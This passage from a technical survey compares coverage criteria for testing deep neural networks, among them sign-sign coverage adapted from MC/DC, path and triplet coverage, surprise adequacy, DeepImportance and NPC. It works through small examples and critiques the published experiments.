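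Their argument is stronger when they separate coverage from the ability to reveal faults. A suite of only adversarial examples may reveal many errors and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so its coverage need not be higher. They also dispute that altered images are weak tests merely because the network still classifies them correctly. They deliberately inserted faults into 101 copies of a network and found that ordinary test images exposed 44 of the copies and altered images 46. The difference is small, and they altered the original test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues had altered only 1,000 of its 10,000 images.

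Despite their critique, Kim and colleagues call the design of the fuzzing experiment straightforward and proper. They accept that NLC can be useful for guiding a test generator, apart from the problem that new tests can lower the NLC score. Guiding a fuzzer only requires judging whether one input is more promising than another, which is easier than telling a developer how much testing remains. For developers, Kim and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each layer. Two suites may then have no clear ranking, because one can score higher on an early layer and the other on a later one.

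## How can interactions between layers be covered?

A measure confined to one layer cannot capture how the next layer uses the activations. In the small network, for example, it misses the removal of the connection from h2 to z. Detecting such a fault requires a criterion that relates neurons in different layers. The best-developed proposal adapts a rule from aviation software testing.

### Conditions and decisions

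Suppose a program runs a certain branch only if

(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4

The whole expression is a decision, and its three comparisons are conditions. Branch coverage requires one test that makes the decision true and one that makes it false, but these two tests may not show whether b matters. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the aviation standard DO-178C prescribes for the most critical software, is stricter because the tester must show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

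Four tests are enough here, while testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight. With values in the order (a, b, c), the test (5, 1, 0) makes the decision true and (0, 1, 0) makes it false, and the two differ only in whether a > 3. The tests (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) show the same for b = 0, and (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4) show it for c ≠ 4.

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. Groups of neurons can also fill either role. A Boolean condition can only switch between true and false, but a neuron can change in two ways. A sign change occurs if the neuron's weighted sum is at least 0 in one of two tests and below 0 in the other, so that ReLU passes the sum on in one case and blocks it in the other. A value change occurs if the sum shifts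 by an amount the tester considers significant, such as a difference of at least 0.2 or a doubling.

This gives four criteria. Each concerns a condition neuron c, a decision neuron d in the next layer, and two tests:

- Sign-sign (SS) coverage: c changes sign, all other neurons in its layer keep their signs, and d changes sign.
- Value-sign (VS) coverage: no neuron in c's layer changes sign, but c changes in value and d changes sign.
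- Sign-value (SV) coverage: c changes sign, all other neurons in its layer keep their signs, and d keeps its sign but changes in value.
- Value-value (VV) coverage: no neuron in c's layer changes sign and neither does d, but both c and d change in value.

The score is the share of neuron pairs (c, d) for which the test suite contains two suitable tests.

In the small network, (1, 0) and (0, 0) satisfy sign-sign coverage for the pair (h1, z):

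| Test | Sum for h1 | Sum for h2 | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.5 | different |
| (0, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | same |

Both h1 and z change sign, but h2 does not. Adding (0, 1) also covers the pair (h2, z). The three tests expose the faulty network that always outputs "different", because it gets (0, 0) wrong.

The missing connection also affects SS coverage. Without it, z is h1 − 0.4, so z cannot become positive while h1 is off. No two tests can then cover (h2, z), and the score stops at 50%. In a network this small, the uncovered pair is enough to identify the fault, but in a large one it would be as ambiguous as a missing on/off combination in DeepCT.

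The other three criteria use some of the information about strength that SS coverage ignores. If a difference of 0.2 counts as significant, the tests (0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0) give VS coverage of (h1, z), because the hidden neuron stays on while its activation drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the answer changes. These tests lie on either side of the point where the answer changes, which is where a wrongly set bias causes wrong answers. The tests (0.4, 0) and (0, 0) give SV coverage, with z falling from −0.1 to −0.4, and (1, 0) and (0.7, 0) give VV coverage.

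### Does the criterion isolate a cause?

MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, but SS coverage fixes only their signs. Their values may still change, so c may not have affected d independently.

SS coverage can attribute a change in a decision to the wrong neuron, as happens in an example that Sun and colleagues use to illustrate it. Three neurons feed a decision neuron with weights 2, −7 and 1. On one test their activations are 0.4, 0 and 0, which gives the decision neuron a sum of 0.8. On the other test the activations are 0, 2 and 0, and the sum is −14. The first neuron has switched off, while the second neuron's own sum has risen from 0 to 2, which does not count as a sign change because the definition treats 0 as positive. The criterion therefore attributes the change in the decision to the first neuron, even though the −14 comes entirely from the second. If the second neuron had stayed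 at 0, the decision neuron's sum would have dropped only to 0, and its sign would not have changed.

SS coverage shows that two sign changes occur together under fairly restrictive conditions. This is more than any within-layer measure can show, but it does not establish an independent effect, as MC/DC does in a program.

### Finding pairs of tests

Pairs of ordinary test images rarely differ in the sign of exactly one neuron in a layer, so Sun and colleagues needed generators that search for suitable pairs. For small and medium-sized networks they use linear programming, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear equations and inequalities. This works because a ReLU network becomes linear once the tester fixes which neurons are on and which are off. The generator takes an image from the dataset, records this on/off pattern up to the decision neuron's layer, and changes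 the entries that the criterion requires. A solver then looks for a second image that produces the new pattern while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible.

The number of neuron pairs grows with the product of the widths of adjacent layers. One of the digit classifiers in the experiments has hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons, giving 260 neurons but 12,793 pairs between adjacent hidden layers. Solving a single problem for this network took 0.58 to 0.91 seconds on a laptop, so covering all these pairs would take nearly three hours even if every first attempt succeeded. A faster variant considers only the ten strongest incoming connections of each decision neuron. It reached similar coverage and found similar shares of errors.

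For networks with millions of neurons, or with activation functions other than ReLU, the group uses a gradient search. It starts from an image and an altered copy. If too many other neurons have changed sign, the search moves the copy back towards the original. Otherwise, it moves the copy further away. If it has not succeeded after a fixed number of steps, it stops. Unlike the solver, it can miss a suitable image nearby.

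### Coverage and errors in the experiments

The solver-based generator ran on ten fully connected digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate. It reached between 86.7% and 100% SS coverage, and at least 93.9% on each of the other three criteria. A test pair counted as an adversarial example if its two images were close together but the network classified them differently. Such pairs made up 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs for SS coverage, 5.0% to 15.8% for VS, 2.4% to 6.7% for SV and 4.5% to 21.1% for VV.

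The high VV scores are less impressive than they look because Sun and colleagues set no minimum change for the condition neuron, though they required the decision neuron's value to grow at least fivefold. Two tests that cover one condition neuron therefore also cover every other neuron in its layer, and the criterion does little to show which of them affected the decision neuron.

On a network that classifies the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the gradient search exceeded 90% SS coverage, and 84.36% of its tests were adversarial. On VGG-16, a much larger photograph classifier, the group sampled 2,000 targets whose conditions were sets of neurons. The share of adversarial tests was 10.5% when a set could contain up to 0.1% of its layer's neurons and 14.6% when it could contain up to 1%.

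The experiments include no comparison with an unguided search for errors, so it is unclear how much of this success is due to the criteria. The gradient search creates its first altered image with the fast gradient sign method, a well-known adversarial attack, so it will find adversarial examples whatever signal guides it afterwards.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues compared criteria by measuring the coverage of ordinary test digits, starting with the zeros and adding one class at a time. The zeros alone brought neuron coverage and two-section coverage above 90% in all ten networks. SS coverage rose almost linearly with the number of classes and stayed far from complete even with all ten classes. Sun and colleagues conclude that SS coverage reflects how many inputs differ in a meaningful way. Each class also adds about a thousand images, so the experiment does not separate the effect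 of variety from that of the number of images, but it does show that SS coverage can still rise when the simpler measures are almost at their maximum.

High coverage did not mean that a network was sound. The group trained two convolutional digit classifiers, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536, and reached at least 99.7% SS coverage on both for the groups of neurons they tested. About 1.6% of the tests were adversarial for the larger network and about 7% for the smaller. SS coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised a network, and a tester can judge the network's quality only from the errors.

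### Which criteria imply neuron coverage?

One criterion subsumes another if every test suite that reaches 100% on the first also reaches 100% on the second. For example, MC/DC subsumes branch coverage. Sun and colleagues prove in the appendix to their 2018 version that SS and VS coverage both subsume neuron coverage. Both criteria require every hidden neuron to serve as a decision neuron, with the network's inputs as conditions for the first hidden layer. A decision neuron must change sign between two paired tests, so it is on in one of them.

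This argument fails for SV and VV coverage, where the decision neuron keeps its sign and may be off in both tests. The workaround in the appendix is to choose a rule for significant value changes that forces each neuron's activation into every section of its range, which implies k-multisection coverage and therefore neuron coverage. SV coverage does not need this workaround, because each hidden neuron is also a condition neuron for the next layer, and SV coverage requires condition neurons to change sign.

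VV coverage does need it. On the tests (0, 1), (0, 0.7) and (0.3, 1), the sum for h1 is −1.1, −0.8 and −0.8, so h1 never fires. No neuron changes sign, but the sums for h1 and h2 and the value of z all shift by 0.3 between the first test and each of the others. With 0.2 as the threshold for a significant change, VV coverage is 100%, while neuron coverage of the hidden layer is only 50%.

With suitable rules for value changes, the four criteria together also subsume neuron boundary coverage (if only the upper bound counts) and top-k neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues place safety coverage at the other extreme. It requires a test for every on/off pattern of the hidden neurons, which is impractical for all but tiny networks. They state that it subsumes SS coverage, but this does not hold for the output layer. In the small network, the tests (0.2, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, 0) produce every possible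 hidden-layer pattern, but the answer is "same" each time, so z never changes sign.

Subsumption applies only to complete coverage, which testers of large networks seldom reach. If one suite scores 60% on SS coverage and another scores 95% on neuron coverage, the proofs do not establish which is better. They also do not show that a suite satisfying the stronger criterion will find more faults, since it can still miss an error that a suite with less coverage happens to find.

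### Two neurons and their successor

Sekhon and Fleming object that Sun's criteria do not cover combinations of neurons within a layer, while DeepCT's combinations leave out the next layer. Their criterion uses triplets made of two neurons from one layer and one from the next. A triplet contains three pairs of neurons, and the tests should put each pair into all four on/off configurations.

In the small network, the only triplet is (h1, h2, z). As before, h1 and h2 can never both be on. The pairs (h1, z) and (h2, z) can take all four configurations, but covering them all requires tests such as (0.2, 0), where h1 is on and the answer is still "same". SS coverage does not require such a test, which would reveal a network that answers "different" whenever h1 or h2 fires.

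With ten random inputs, triplet coverage averaged 8.9% across three models that classify digits. After 550 guided tests, the average was 31%, while neuron coverage was 98.5%. The smallest model, LeNet-1, reached 11.6% triplet coverage because configurations with a neuron off were rare. The largest, LeNet-5, has 651,720 triplets, and updating its coverage took about two seconds.

The networks disagreed on 483 of the 550 tests (87.8%). Sekhon and Fleming compare this figure with error rates of 11% or less for earlier methods and see it as support for finer coverage. The comparison is unfair because their count includes inputs on which the networks disagreed before any alteration, and because the earlier methods used different oracles.

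### Paths and contributions

DeepPath follows chains of neurons over more than two layers. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as treating the network as a weighted directed graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A path takes one neuron from each of several successive layers, and a state path also specifies whether each neuron is on or off. According to Guo and colleagues, a test covers a state path if it produces exactly that sequence of on and off states. DeepPath has three criteria, all for paths of a chosen length l: activated path coverage, output activated path coverage and full state path coverage.

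A path of l neurons has 2^l possible states. If each layer has s neurons, there are s^l paths through l successive layers and therefore (2s)^l state paths. With 100 neurons per layer, this comes to 40,000 state paths for two layers, 8 million for three and 1.6 billion for four. Each test puts every path into one state, so it covers 1/2^l of all state paths. This is 12.5% for three layers but less than 0.1% for ten.

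Longer paths can distinguish behaviour that pairs cannot. A test may cover no new pair of adjacent neurons and still send activity through a new sequence of three. But neurons that are on together may be unrelated. *NPC* (2022) criticises DeepPath's paths as merely syntactic connections whose meaning is unknown, and selects its own paths with an attribution method. In the small network, the path from h1 to z is in the state off–on for (0, 1), although h2 alone produced the answer. In a wide layer, a neuron whose connection to its successor has a weight of zero would often be on at the same time as that successor, and full state path coverage would count the path as tested.

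The weights enter the calculation in DeepCon, which Guo and colleagues also describe. The contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer is

contribution(i, j, x) = out(i, x) × weight(i, j)

and contribution coverage is the share of connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold for at least one test. If the connection from h2 to z has a weight of zero, its contribution is always zero and the connection remains uncovered. This is a more direct check than a search for two tests that differ in one sign.

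Contribution coverage still records only whether each connection has passed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) give both connections to z a contribution of 0.9 and reach 100% contribution coverage. The same two tests gave full neuron coverage but could not expose the network that always outputs "different". Contribution coverage also misses connections that suppress their successors. A negative weight on a ReLU neuron's output never gives a positive contribution, so such a connection cannot pass a positive threshold, however strong its influence.

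The number of targets differs by several orders of magnitude. For three successive layers of 100 neurons each, the definitions give:

| Criterion | What the tester counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons | 300 |
| Sign-sign coverage | pairs in adjacent layers | 20,000 |
| Contribution coverage | connections | 20,000 |
| Triplet coverage | triplets | 990,000 |
| Full state path coverage | state paths of three neurons | 8,000,000 |

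With millions of targets, as with top-k patterns, almost any input may count as new.

### Comparing whole activation traces

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input is to a network, without listing neurons or paths to cover. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue that counting covered neurons gives little information about the value of an individual input. They record the activations of many neurons on one input as a vector, the activation trace, and compare it with the traces of the training data. They advise testers to choose inputs that range from familiar to surprising, but not so surprising that they are irrelevant, such as traffic signs for a classifier of animals.

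The distance-based version works for classifiers. Let x be a new input, x_a the training input with the most similar trace among those that the network puts in the same class as x, and x_b the training input closest to x_a among those that it puts in any other class. Then

dist_a = distance between the traces of x and x_a

dist_b = distance between the traces of x_a and x_b

DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

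Dividing by dist_b expresses the distance relative to the gap between classes. Suppose the small network's training data contain only (0.9, 0), which it classifies as "different", and (0.3, 0), which it classifies as "same". Their hidden traces are (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0), so dist_b is 0.6. The new input (0.6, 0), which the network also classifies as "different", has the trace (0.5, 0). This is 0.3 from the first training input's trace, so the new input's surprise is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The input (1, 0) has the trace (0.9, 0) and a surprise of 0.17. It would increase boundary coverage because it pushes h1 beyond its training range, but (0.6, 0) has the higher surprise because it lies closer to the other class.

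A second version estimates the density of training traces around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density. It also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, but it requires too much computation to use on all neurons at once, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo apply it to one layer.

To turn surprise into a coverage criterion, they choose an upper limit U and divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets:

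SC(T) = (buckets that contain the surprise of at least one test) / n

With U = 1 and n = 5, the two inputs above fall into the third and first buckets, so surprise coverage is 40%. The limit U is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum. For the density-based version, it was set by hand to 2,000 for the digit classifier and to 5 for one of the steering networks.

### What surprise predicted

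The original experiments used a digit classifier, a CIFAR-10 classifier and two steering networks. Test images with higher surprise were harder to classify correctly. Surprise also helped to recognise adversarial examples. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained a simple detector on the surprise values of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images and tested it on 9,000 of each. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. With distance-based surprise over all neurons, the ROC-AUC was 97% to 99% for digits and 72% to 93% for CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

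After the researchers added five sets of 1,000 adversarial digits to the 10,000 test digits, distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. The additions also made the test suite larger, which may again explain part of the rise.

The best-known figure from the paper, an improvement of up to 77.5%, concerns retraining. The researchers drew 100 adversarial images at a time, either from the lowest quarter of the surprise range or from wider ranges, and trained the network further on them. For one type of adversarial digit, accuracy was 15.60% after training with the lowest quarter and 27.69% with the full range, a gain of about 12 percentage points, or 77.5% in relative terms. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. When the researchers measured surprise by density for the same type of digit, the full range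 did worse than the lowest quarter (23.70% against 25.81%). Variety therefore plausibly helps retraining, but not consistently, and better retraining does not show that high surprise coverage finds more faults.

Surprise adequacy uses the full strength of each activation, so it relies on neurons' on/off states less than the other criteria in this group do. Surprise coverage then discards most of this detail by reducing each test to a single number, so two inputs that are unusual in different ways fall into the same bucket if their distances match. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes it as an open question whether surprise can approximate the boundaries of a model's behaviour.

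It is also doubtful that surprise captures interactions between layers. Guo and colleagues class it with the path criteria because a trace can span several layers, but the formula for the distance between two traces ignores which neuron feeds which, so shuffling the neurons among the layers would not change the distance. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, traces from the best single layer detected four of the five attacks better than traces of all neurons did.

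## Can coverage be tied to the neurons that drive a decision?

The criteria described so far count a neuron or connection the same way whether it decides the network's answer or hardly affects it. For example, a state path in DeepPath may consist of neurons that just happen to be active together. Another group of criteria uses an attribution method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a particular answer, then requires the tests to exercise the neurons that contributed most.

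### How relevance propagation works

Several of these criteria use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Bach and colleagues published in 2015. It takes the score of the class that the network chose and passes it back, layer by layer, to the input. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what they added to its sum. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, use this rule for a fully connected layer:

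R(j) = Σ_k [out(j) × weight(j, k) / (Σ_i out(i) × weight(i, k) + ε)] × R(k)

R(j) is the relevance of neuron j, k indexes the neurons in the next layer, and i indexes all neurons in j's own layer. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

A network with two hidden neurons, a and b, is enough to follow the calculation:

a = ReLU(0.3·x1 + 0.2·x2)

b = ReLU(0.2·x1 + 1.2·x2)

score = 3a + 0.5b

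On the input (1, 0.5), neuron a has an activation of 0.4 and neuron b has an activation of 0.8. The score is 1.6, and each neuron's relevance is the amount it adds to that score, which is 1.2 for a and 0.4 for b. So a has three times the relevance of b, although b fires twice as strongly. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would count only b.

The next step divides these amounts between the inputs. Three quarters of a's sum came from x1, so x1 receives 0.9 of a's 1.2 units of relevance and x2 receives 0.3. Only a quarter of b's sum came from x1, so x1 receives 0.1 of b's 0.4 units and x2 receives 0.3. The totals are 1.0 for x1 and 0.6 for x2. Relevance adds up to 1.6 in every layer, apart from the effect of ε.

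Relevance can also be negative. If b's weight were −0.5, the score would be 0.8, with 1.2 from a and −0.4 from b. Neuron b would then count as evidence against the class.

### DeepImportance

Gerasimou and colleagues built this calculation into a tool called DeepImportance. The tester picks one layer, by default the last hidden layer. The tool runs the training data through the network, adds up each neuron's relevance over all inputs and selects the m neurons with the highest totals. In most experiments, m was between 6 and 12.

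The tool then groups the training activations of each selected neuron with k-means, which sorts values around a given number of centres. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when groups are compact and far apart. The groups therefore follow the values that the neuron tends to take, unlike the equal sections used in k-multisection coverage.

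A coverage target consists of one cluster from each selected neuron. A test covers the combination whose centres lie closest to its own activations, and importance-driven coverage (IDC) is

IDC(T) = combinations covered by at least one test / all combinations

The number of combinations is the product of the neurons' cluster counts, so three neurons with two, two and three clusters give 12. In the experiments, six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. All 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10^25. The number of neurons chosen, m, therefore largely determines the coverage score. On LeNet-4, the standard test digits covered 58.8% of the combinations for six neurons but only 4.5% for twelve.

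Gerasimou and colleagues suggest that combinations missing from the training data may represent edge cases. Some may be impossible, like the DeepCT configuration in which h1 and h2 are both on.

The evaluation used the three LeNet digit classifiers, a CIFAR-10 classifier and the steering network Dave-2. To test whether the selected neurons were important, the researchers altered the most relevant pixels in each test image, up to 10% of the total, and measured the distance between the neurons' original and new activations. On LeNet-4, the average distance was 4.79 for the selected neurons and 1.09 for the same number of random ones. The figures were 112.0 and 47.2 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and 2.83 and 1.16 for Dave-2.

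The experiment is weak evidence that the selected neurons are important. Relevance grows with activation, so these neurons probably had larger activations and therefore more room to change. Relevance propagation also selected both the pixels and the neurons. Finally, a neuron's importance depends on how it affects the network's answer, but the experiment only measured how the pixels affect the neurons.

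In a second experiment, the group added noise to either the most relevant 2% of pixels or an equal number of random pixels, then combined each altered set with the original test set. IDC was higher for noise on relevant pixels in all 20 comparisons, across five networks and four values of m. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage were higher for random noise in every network. The differences are small, however. With six neurons on LeNet-4, IDC was 65.8% for relevant pixels and 64.2% for random ones, each with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

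Adversarial examples also raised IDC. On the same network, noisy digits increased it from 58.8% to 62.0%, and four types of adversarial digits increased it to between 62.8% and 66.5%. Neuron boundary coverage rose from 7.9% to 41.0% for one of these attacks and not at all for another. IDC thus rose for more kinds of attack, though by much less for some of them.

### Critical decision paths

DeepImportance covers one layer at a time, while *NPC* (neuron path coverage) follows relevance through all of them. For a given input, NPC ranks the neurons in each layer by relevance and selects those with positive relevance, starting from the highest, until their total relevance exceeds a proportion α of the output score. In the network with a and b, the total must exceed 1.12 when α = 0.7, so a alone is enough. When α = 0.8, it must exceed 1.28, so b is needed too. The neurons selected in all layers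 form the input's critical decision path, which is a sequence of groups because a layer can supply many neurons.

The method next extracts a path for every training input and groups the paths by the class the network predicted. Within each class, k-means divides the paths into a few clusters, four or seven in the final experiments. Brown cats and yellow cats, for example, might end up in different clusters. The method then merges each cluster into one abstract path, keeping only the neurons that occur in more than a proportion β of the cluster's paths. With β = 0.7 and a cluster of 100 paths, a neuron has to be on more than 70 of them.

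Structure-based coverage (SNPC) compares the path of a new test with every abstract path of its predicted class. The similarity in one layer is

J = neurons on both paths / neurons on at least one of the paths

If the test's path contains neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the abstract path contains 2, 3 and 4, J is 2/4 = 0.5. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal buckets, 200 in the experiments, and counts how many the suite has filled:

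SNPC(T) = filled buckets / (classes × abstract paths per class × layers × buckets)

Activation-based coverage (ANPC) depends on how strongly the critical neurons fire. For each abstract path of the predicted class, it searches the corresponding cluster for the training input whose own path is most similar to the test input's. It measures the distance between the two inputs' activations on the abstract path's neurons, again layer by layer, and sorts the distances into buckets up to a chosen limit.

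For a classifier with ten classes, four abstract paths per class and five layers, SNPC has 40,000 buckets. Each test fills at most 20 of them, so 1,000 tests can cover at most 50%. Full coverage would also require inputs that may not exist, because the network would have to put them in a class even though their paths have almost nothing in common with that class's usual paths.

*NPC* distinguishes two causes of failure. An input may follow a path unlike any in the training data, or it may follow a path that belongs to the wrong class. SNPC is better suited to the first. If an image of a dog follows a typical cat path, the network classifies it as a cat, and the tester compares its path with cat paths. The similarity is high, and ordinary cat images have probably already filled that bucket, so the dog image adds no coverage.

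### Do the paths matter to the answer?

To check the paths, the researchers set the outputs of all neurons on an input's path to zero and recorded whether the network's answer changed. They then did the same with all the neurons off the path. These are the results on the training data for the values of α they adopted:

| Network | Neurons on the path | Answers changed without the path | Answers changed without the rest |
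|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five-layer network | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| House numbers, AlexNet | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG16 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The last column shows that in four of the five networks, silencing roughly 80% of the neurons left nearly every answer unchanged. This may be partly due to how the method selects neurons, because the silenced ones include those with negative relevance, which support other classes.

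The changes in the third column are easier to produce. Zeroing an eighth or more of the neurons in every layer might disrupt a network even if they were chosen at random. The table has no random comparison, but a further experiment partly makes up for this. The researchers split each layer's critical neurons into five equal groups by relevance and silenced one group at a time. In the digit classifier, silencing the top group changed 99.1% of answers and silencing the bottom group changed 49.0%. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the figures were 97.9% and 22.6%. Because the groups were the same size, the ranking itself must be informative.

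The 12-layer CIFAR-10 network is a puzzling exception. Silencing the top group, about 4% of all neurons, changed only 9.1% of answers. *NPC* takes this to mean that all the neurons on these paths matter. But the researchers also merged all the paths of each class into one, keeping only the neurons that appeared on more than 90% of those paths. Silencing these neurons, also about 4% of the network, changed 90.9% of answers. In this case, neurons that recur throughout a class had far more effect than the neurons with the highest relevance for the particular image.

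The paths differed between classes. In the digit classifier, the average similarity was 0.63 for images in the same predicted class and 0.39 for images in different classes. Clusters within one class differed about as much as separate classes did, with a similarity of 0.38. The researchers infer that the network recognises one class in several ways. Some clusters support this, such as one with fours that look like nines, but clustering any varied set of paths will produce groups that differ from each other.

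The coverage experiments began with 1,000 correctly classified test images. The researchers replaced between 1% and 10% of them with natural errors or adversarial examples. This kept the suites the same size, so added inputs alone could not raise the score, as they could in the *DeepGauge* experiment. SNPC and ANPC rose with the share of errors more steadily than most other criteria, including IDC. However, the researchers rescaled each criterion to its own range of change, so the results show the direction of the response but not its size.

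They also tested whether coverage reflects how evenly a suite's answers are spread over the classes. For suites of 500 inputs, the average correlation was 0.87 for SNPC and 0.23 for IDC. For ANPC, the paper reports averages of 0.601 with 100 inputs and 0.893 with 500, but the values it lists for the four networks average only 0.30 and 0.49. SNPC has a built-in advantage in this test because each class has its own buckets, so a suite whose answers all fall in one class cannot fill the buckets of the other nine.

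Path coverage takes longer to compute than neuron coverage. For 1,000 inputs, SNPC took 8.8 seconds on the digit classifier and 119.8 seconds on the ImageNet network, while neuron coverage took 0.7 and 30.5 seconds. These times exclude the initial extraction of paths from the training data.

### Causal links and Markov chains

Relevance describes how a score divides among neurons, not what would happen if one of them behaved differently. The thesis *Causality Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* warns that interpretation techniques often rely on correlations, which spurious patterns in the data can distort. In *CC*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) instead propose causality-aware coverage, which models the network as a graph where an arrow from one neuron to another means the first has a causal effect on the second.

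According to Guo and colleagues, the tester infers such a graph from the activations the test suite produces and compares it with a reference graph. Coverage depends on which causal links the tests can falsify. To decide whether a link exists, the method sorts activations into intervals and applies a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two quantities vary independently.

A causal analysis needs more than a correlation between two neurons, as the small network shows. Suppose again that the connection from h2 to z is missing, so that z = h1 − 0.4. Whenever h2 fires, h1 is off and z is −0.4. When h2 is off, z is often higher. So h2 and z are correlated, although h2 has no effect on z. The correlation disappears among inputs with the same value of h1.

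Markov chain coverage, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses critical decision paths. As Guo and colleagues explain, it summarises the paths as a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The tester builds one table from the training data and another from the test data, then compares them by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The method divides each layer's range of divergence into buckets and scores the tests by the share of buckets they reach.

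Suppose paths through a critical neuron continue to neuron p for 80% of training inputs and to q for 20%. Tests that split evenly between p and q would have a positive divergence and could reach a new bucket. As with surprise coverage, the bucket records only the size of the difference, not its kind.

### Neurons described in words

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, argue that different neurons often respond to the same visual feature, so covering each of them may add little. Their fuzzer, NSGen, therefore compares descriptions of what the important neurons respond to.

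The first step is to give each neuron a short description. In these networks a "neuron" is a convolutional filter, a unit that looks for one pattern across the whole image. NSGen finds the 15 images that activate the filter most and marks the regions responsible. A captioning model, trained on about 20,000 filters that people had described, then proposes phrases for these regions. NSGen chooses the phrase d that maximises

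log p(d | X) − log p(d)

where X is the set of marked images. The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any filter.

During fuzzing, NSGen uses integrated gradients to find the most important filter in each of five or ten chosen layers, for both the seed image and its altered version. This attribution method gradually changes the input from a blank image to the real one and adds up the contributions to the network's output along the way. For each image, NSGen puts the filters' descriptions into a sentence of the form "a photo of [class] with [descriptions]". CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, turns both sentences into vectors, and NSGen keeps the altered image if the similarity between them is below a threshold. NSGen therefore has no list of neurons or paths to complete.

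Huang and colleagues compared NSGen with twelve coverage criteria on three networks and four image datasets, using the fuzzing set-up of Yuan and colleagues. NSGen produced between 21.4% and 61.2% more wrong answers than NLC. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, for example, 8,075 of its 10,000 images caused errors, compared with 5,010 for NLC. On average, NSGen produced almost five times as many wrong answers as causality-aware coverage. Its lead over TensorFuzz's distance rule was much smaller on some datasets. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet50, NSGen produced 9,653 wrong answers and the distance rule produced 9,320.

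The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions. NSGen's sentences include the network's predicted class, so an alteration that changes the prediction makes the sentences less similar even if the important filters stay the same. NSGen therefore tends to keep images that cause errors, whereas most of the other criteria don't use the predicted class. Removing the class name from the sentences would test more fairly whether neuron descriptions help.

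### When the attribution is wrong

If relevance propagation picks the wrong neurons, a tester can reach high coverage of neurons that have little to do with the answer. Suppose, for example, that the small network has a separate output for "same", with the score 0.4 − h1 − h2. On (0.2, 0), h1 is 0.1 and the score is 0.3. Because h1 is the only hidden neuron with a nonzero contribution to the sum, the rule above gives it the entire score, a relevance of +0.3. Yet h1 counts against "same", because the score would rise to 0.4 if h1 were off.

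The error arises because the bias of 0.4 produces the positive score, and the rule must assign that score to some neuron. Gerasimou and colleagues redistribute the bias's share among the layer's neurons. If each receives half, h1 has a relevance of 0.1 and h2, which is off, has 0.2, so both are still positive. Integrated gradients, with (0, 0) as the blank input, instead gives h1 a contribution of −0.1, which has the right sign. Two attribution methods that guide test generators can therefore differ on whether a neuron supports an answer. Biases may matter less in large networks, but the error here occurs on an ordinary input.

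Masking would expose this mistake, because the network still answers "same" when h1 is set to zero. The check in *NPC* is therefore a useful safeguard, and it is more direct than the distances that Gerasimou and colleagues measured. But masking cannot reveal the role of neurons that are already off. On (0, 0), the network answers "same" because neither h1 nor h2 fires, so setting them to zero changes nothing.

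*NPC* also used masking to choose α, β and the number of clusters, so good results on the same training data partly reflect that choice, although the paper reports similar trends on test data. The stability of the paths is harder to judge. In AlexNet, the paths of two images in the same class had an average similarity of only 0.48. The network may process those images differently, or small changes in relevance may move neurons on and off the path. Comparing an image with a barely altered copy would help to separate these explanations.

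Gerasimou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs further testing with other attribution methods. *NPC* presents its coverage criteria as usable without relevance propagation, provided that another method can identify the critical neurons. A tester could compute the same criterion with two attribution methods and compare how the scores rank test suites. If the rankings differ, the result depends on the attribution method as well as the tests.

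### Dependence on training data and classes

DeepImportance, NPC and Markov chain coverage all take their reference from the training data, so a gap in that data becomes a gap in the reference. The network's mistakes also carry over into NPC's reference, because NPC groups training inputs by predicted class. This avoids the need for correct labels, but if the network has learned to confuse certain dogs with cats, the path those dogs share becomes part of what NPC treats as normal cat behaviour. For the faulty small network that outputs "different" for every input, NPC would have no paths for "same".

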